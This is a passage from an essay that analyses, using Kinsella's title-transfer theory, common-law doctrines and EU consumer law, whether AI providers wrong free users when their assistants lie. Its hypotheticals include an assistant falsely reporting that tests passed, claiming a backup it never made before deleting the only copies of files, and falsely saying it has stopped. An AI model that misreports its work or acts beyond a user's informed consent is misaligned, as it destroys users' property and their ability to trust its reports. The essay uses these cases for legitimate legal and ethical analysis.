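Someone who thinks people own their personal data can reject this, and the free user might then have a claim of fraud. She would still need to show that she handed over the data on condition of truthful reports. The provider would also have received much of the data before the assistant lied, which is the same difficulty as with the prepaid subscription.

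A recent change at Google shows how little Kinsella's theory offers people who care about their data. In March 2026 Google said that it showed no adverts in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, to people who connected their apps to it, and that this wasn't changing "right now". By October it was testing such adverts, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. Google says it will not base them directly on a user's Gmail inbox, but it may use summaries and inferences drawn from connected apps. Someone who connected her mailbox in March because AI Mode had no adverts can disconnect it, but she has no claim under Kinsella's theory because she transferred title to nothing. Google had also hardly promised to keep adverts out, since it said only that this wasn't changing "right now".

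### Attention as payment

Not every free user sees adverts. OpenAI began showing them in February 2026 to American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-cost Go plan, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026). By 21 October it was extending them to a total of 89 countries, The Business Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports. The Romanian article *Google anunță și mai multe reclame în motorul de căutare* reports that Google is taking its AI Mode adverts to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. It adds that Google can now show them at several points in one conversation in the United States. Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of adverts.

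Attention works rather like a price. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* notes that people on the free plan can refuse adverts if they accept fewer messages a day. But looking at an advert is an action, like painting a house, and by Kinsella's reasoning nobody can own an action. So if the assistant lies to a user who has sat through ten adverts, the provider never had title to her attention and cannot return it.

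The provider does hold the advertisers' money. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. If an advertiser agrees to pay only for valid clicks and OpenAI charges it for clicks by a computer program, the advertiser has the same complaint as Karen. Although OpenAI could not sell ads without users, a user whom the assistant misled on the same page does not have that complaint.

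The sums would be small even if attention did count as payment. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026), OpenAI reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users. That is roughly a dollar a year per user, though more per person who sees adverts. But people on the Go plan also pay a fee, which a false report could affect as it could any other subscription fee.

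### Permission to use a computer

The freelancer has a much better argument if she gave the assistant access to something she owns. Free users increasingly do this. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that in November 2026 Google made Gemini's task mode, previously part of a $19.99 plan, free in six countries.

Suppose the freelancer's server is nearly full. The free assistant writes, "I have made a backup. May I delete the old files?" She says yes, and it deletes them, but it never made a backup.

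Kinsella distinguishes a guest from a trespasser by the owner's consent. The freelancer agreed only to the removal of files that existed somewhere else, so deleting her sole copies was a use of her server without her consent. By Kinsella's definition, that is aggression whether or not she paid for the assistant, just as a plumber who works for free can still trespass.

The condition is also easier to prove here than with the $20 subscription. She doesn't need to rely on custom or what providers and users generally understand, because the assistant mentioned the backup in the request she approved.

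The free user's claim could also be much larger than a paying customer's. A customer who paid $40 for invented test results can ask for $40. The free user is claiming for damage to her own property, so she could ask for the cost of recreating the files, which might be thousands of dollars. The provider may not have known that the backup was missing. That would matter if she accused it of theft, but a person who mistakes a stranger's car for his own and drives off has still used it without permission and should pay for any dent. Kinsella also counts negligence as a ground for compensation, so the user could argue that the provider should have made its software check for a backup before deleting anything.

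Permission can remain valid even when a lie preceded it. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), a television programme had sent people posing as patients into eye clinics with hidden cameras, and a US federal appeals court rejected the clinics' trespass claim. Judge Richard Posner compared the testers to a restaurant critic who conceals his identity when he orders a meal, and whom nobody would call a trespasser. He contrasted the critic with a busybody who gets into a house by pretending to read the meter. The distinction is not sharp, but the title-transfer theory suggests one way to draw it. The householder admits the caller only to read the meter, whereas the restaurant admits anyone who orders and pays. The assistant's lie about the backup is like the false meter reader's. If the assistant had said that the deletion would take two minutes and it took ten, that falsehood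 would probably not have limited what she agreed to.

If the freelancer had told the assistant at the start that it could delete anything in one folder, a later lie about what it had deleted would come too late to affect her consent. The false denial about the log file also came too late to affect her consent, and only made it harder for her to find out what had happened.

The freelancer can also withdraw her permission. Kinsella compares a standing permission to a woman's promise of a kiss at the end of a date. Her companion may rely on the promise until she says otherwise, because only her most recent consent counts. If the freelancer types "stop" and the assistant falsely replies that it has stopped, any further deletions are without her consent.

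A more awkward limit is that Kinsella does not treat information as property, so the user's claim concerns the disk, not the words and numbers on it. If she owns the server, deleting files from it alters her property. If she keeps the same files in an online storage account, the disks belong to the storage company. The theory would then treat the deletion as a use of the company's property, and she would have to rely on her agreement with the company. Most people would think she had lost the same thing in both cases, so this result counts against Kinsella's view of information more than against the user's complaint.

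A free assistant can also have access to the user's money. Rijo reports that Google lets Gemini users in the United States pay by card through the assistant. Suppose a free assistant wrongly tells a user that a $50 train ticket is refundable, and she tells it to buy the ticket. Her permission to charge the card arguably covered only a refundable ticket. But it is hard to call the railway a thief, because it described the ticket correctly. The railway has the $50, and the assistant's provider has none of it. Her best complaint is still against the provider, for operating a tool that spent her money in a way she had not allowed.

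### A lie that leads to a purchase

A free user may later start paying, and a lie told before the first payment avoids the timing problem of the prepaid subscription. Suppose the false report of 40 passed tests persuades the freelancer to subscribe for $20. Title to the $20 still passes, as it did with the April renewal, because she was not paying for those tests.

If the free assistant wrongly says, "The paid version can restore your deleted log file," the statement describes what the user is about to buy. She then pays on the condition that the paid version can restore the file, much as Karen pays on the condition that the apples are fit to eat. That condition fails, so the $20 is still hers, but the provider has stolen it only if it knows the claim was false. A provider whose free assistant regularly recommends the subscription would find it hard to deny that the recommendation was part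 of the sale.

Sometimes a free user pays another business. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. If a shoe shop's sponsored agent falsely tells a free user that a pair of $80 boots is waterproof and she buys them from the shop, her claim is for the $80 that the shop holds. Any fee OpenAI earned came out of the shop's money. Although the conversation was free, the lie still affected her property because it led her to pay for the boots.

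### When an employer pays

Many people who pay nothing for an assistant use one that their employer pays for. Suppose a web agency pays $40 for each completed test run, and the assistant tells one of the agency's developers that the tests passed when none ran. Under the title-transfer theory, the $40 still belongs to the agency. It makes no difference that the assistant deceived the developer and not the agency, as with the mother who paid for the picture.

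The developer has no claim of her own. If she loses a $500 bonus because of the faulty database, she is in the same position as a free user, since nothing she owned went to the provider. The agency could have protected her when it made the agreement. In an article that Kinsella quotes, the legal scholar Nikolaos Davrados mentions agreements that are "triangular in form", in which two parties arrange a benefit for a third. The provider could agree that $100 of its money becomes the property of any developer to whom its assistant gives a false report of work. In title-transfer terms, that is another conditional transfer. A provider that disclaims accuracy is unlikely to offer it, however.

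The developer can make only some decisions for the agency. If she notices that the tests never run and says nothing, her silence counts as the agency's acceptance of the false reports only if the agency has put her in charge of what it buys. An employee who merely uses the assistant can't give away her employer's money by keeping quiet. Her authority over access may also be limited. The agency may have authorised her to let the assistant edit code, but not to let it delete a client's archive. Her "yes" to the deletion would then not be the owner's consent, even if the backup existed.

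### Legal protection for people who rely without paying

Outside libertarian theory, courts and legislators protect some people who relied on a statement and paid nothing for it. American courts enforce some promises this way under *promissory estoppel*. Under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a promise can bind the person who made it if they should have expected someone else to act on it, the other person did, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise". Evers's student, whose uncle stopped paying for Harvard, might win in an American court even though he had given nothing in return.

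The doctrine would help a free user if the assistant had said, "I will keep your old files for 30 days," and a court treated this as the provider's promise. It applies poorly to "All 40 tests passed," because that is a claim about the past rather than a promise.

Kinsella argues that the doctrine is circular because reliance is reasonable only if courts already protect it. The law of his own state, Louisiana, gives this argument some support. Its Civil Code protects reasonable reliance on a promise, but treats reliance on a gratuitous promise made without the required formalities as unreasonable. The legislature thus decides what people may reasonably rely on by deciding what courts will enforce. This rule would exclude most free users from the protection.

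The circularity argument is much weaker against reliance on statements of fact. If a farmer tells a driver that the bridge ahead has collapsed, the driver can reasonably turn round, because farmers usually know about local bridges and have no reason to lie. His decision is reasonable whether or not a court would compensate him. The freelancer also had reason to believe a report from the only party that could have run the tests. Kinsella can still say that she relied on it at her own risk, but he describes this as the libertarian's default assumption, and the circularity argument does not prove it.

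English law protects some reliance on statements of fact. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency had its bank ask Heller, the bank of the agency's client Easipower, whether Easipower could pay its bills. Heller replied without charge that the company was good for its ordinary business. Easipower collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who takes on responsibility for information he gives can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. Lord Devlin described such a relationship as "equivalent to contract", with only the payment missing.

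This principle would suit a free user well. It could cover her whole $4,000 loss, including the part that arose because she believed the report, whereas the title-transfer theory would give a paying customer only her $40. But the agency lost, because Heller had given its reference "without responsibility" and the judges held that it had therefore not taken any on. AI providers include similar disclaimers in their terms and beside the chat box. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), however, the House of Lords held that it was unreasonable for a surveyor to rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. A free user would have to persuade a court that her case was closer to the house buyer's than to the agency's. Not having paid would count against her, since the judges in the surveyor's case were influenced by the buyer having in effect paid for the valuation.

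The European Union deals with free services more directly. Directive 2019/770, whose rules have applied since January 2022, gives consumers rights when digital services are faulty. It covers consumers who pay a price. It also covers those who provide personal data instead, unless the company uses that data only to supply the service or comply with the law. The directive would normally cover a provider that uses chats to train models or choose adverts.

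The service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, which depend partly on the company's advertising. A company can supply less only if it specifically tells the consumer about the shortcoming and she expressly and separately accepts it. A general accuracy warning in the terms of use is probably not enough to cover invented test results. If the service is faulty, the consumer can require the company to fix it, and if that fails she can end the contract. A consumer who provides personal data instead of money can end it even over a minor fault. She cannot get a price reduction, because there was no price, and the directive leaves any compensation for her losses to national law.

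EU legislators did all this without treating data as property. The directive's preamble says that personal data cannot be considered a commodity, so a consumer's rights arise from providing data, not from owning it. Kinsella would agree that data isn't property, but would deny that providing it gives her those rights. The preamble also excludes people who only see adverts to get access to a service and have no contract with the company, which is much how Kinsella would treat attention.

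Because the freelancer used the assistant for work, the directive would not cover her unless her country had extended it. It would cover someone who used the same free plan to sort family photographs.

### Whether honesty should depend on payment

Suppose two people ask the same assistant to run the same 40 tests. One pays $40 on completion and the other uses the free plan. If the title-transfer rule against fraud were the only rule, inventing the results could cost the provider $40 in the first case and nothing in the second. The honesty rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models don't depend on whether the user pays.

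A defender of the fraud rule can say it is meant to be narrow. It determines when a court may use force against a provider, and disappointment with a gift is a poor reason for force. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them could sue over any false answer, the company might well stop offering a free plan, and people who can't afford a subscription would lose the most. Accepting the rule also doesn't mean approving of lies to free users. A libertarian provider can forbid its assistant to mislead anyone and still believe that a court should hear only the customer whose property is at stake.

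However, an assistant could hardly use the fraud rule to decide how to behave. It would need to know whether the user had paid, whether she did so before or after the report, whether her employer had set a condition, and whether she was about to give the assistant access to her files because of what it said. Often it can't find out. The rule also wouldn't account for people outside the conversation. The shop paid the freelancer $60 to test its database, and it is no better off if she got the false report from a free plan.

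An honesty rule that applies whether or not the user pays avoids these problems, but a free user may be unable to enforce it. The provider wrote the rule and can change it, and the user has no payment to withhold. Such rules also go well beyond what most people would want a court to supervise, since they discourage white lies and misleading omissions as well as invented work. They are therefore better suited to training an assistant than to deciding lawsuits.

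A provider can treat both users honestly without giving them the same service. In October 2026 Google limited people without a Gemini subscription to 3.5 Flash-Lite and reserved its Pro model for those who pay at least $19.99 a month, according to The News International's *Google Gemini access is changing*. Free users can get more false reports even if nobody decides to deceive them, because smaller models can be worse at admitting what they have not done, as OpenAI found with its own. A provider can reasonably spend less on people who pay nothing, and its free assistant may be able to run fewer tests, but "I have not run the tests" takes no more computing to write than "All 40 tests passed."
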